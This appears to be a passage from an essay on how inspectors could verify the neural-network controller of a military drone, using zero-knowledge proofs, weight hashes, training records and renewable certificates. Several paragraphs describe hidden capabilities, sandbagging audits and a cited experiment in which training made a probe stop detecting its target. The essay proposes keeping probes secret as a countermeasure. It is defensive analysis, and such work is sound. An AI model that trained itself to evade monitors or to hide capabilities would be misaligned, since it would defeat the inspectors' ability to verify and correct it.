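- A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner prove that a calculation on secret weights gave a certain result. For example, the owner could prove that the network solved 212 of 10,000 route puzzles.

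They say these tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale. Efficiency should matter less for a controller with a few thousand weights than for a large language model. But a zero-knowledge proof covers only a calculation that someone has specified. An inspector who wanted to explore the network and follow up on surprises, as the auditors in the sandbagging game did, would need an enclave or direct access.

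The inspector would also have to confirm that the drone runs the network they examined. They could compute a short fingerprint of the examined weights, called a cryptographic hash, and compare it with the hash of the weights on the drone. Even a tiny change to the weights would almost certainly change the hash, which matters because, as the edits to Qwen showed, changing a few numbers can be enough to unlock a capability. But a matching hash shows only that the drone stores the right weights. The inspector would also need evidence from the hardware that the drone uses them, and would have to check the prompt, the memory and whether any outputs are fed back as inputs.

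A record of how the network was trained would also help. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save copies of the weights they are training, and that developers keep enough information to prove how each copy came about. He intended this for enforcing rules on large training runs, but an inspector could also use such a record to check whether the training data included route planning and whether anyone had trained the network to hide something.

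This last possibility is more serious for a weapon than for most commercial models, because the country under inspection controls training. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a probe stopped detecting anything it was meant to detect, though only when the researchers had access to the probe or controlled training. If a country knew which probes the inspector would use, it could train its controller to evade them. The inspector should therefore choose the probes after the country has committed to a fingerprint, and keep them secret until then.

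The certificate would also need renewing. Clymer and colleagues compare approval of an AI system to certificates in other industries, which expire, and want auditors to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the argument. Any update to the drone's weights would require a new inspection. A better elicitation method might also require one, even if the weights stayed the same, because it could reveal a capability the inspector had missed.

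Inspectors can re-examine a network only if someone keeps the original available. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers could no longer query the main model involved. A treaty could require each country to store a sealed copy of every network it deploys, along with the software needed to run it.

An inspector also can't prevent a country from retraining the network after the inspection. Goemans and colleagues note a similar problem with public weights, which a developer can't take back if the safety case turns out to be wrong. The elicitation budget in the certificate would have to reflect the resources the country could use, rather than what the inspector could try in a few weeks. Between inspections, someone would have to check the fingerprints of randomly chosen drones, because a country could replace the approved weights with a software update.
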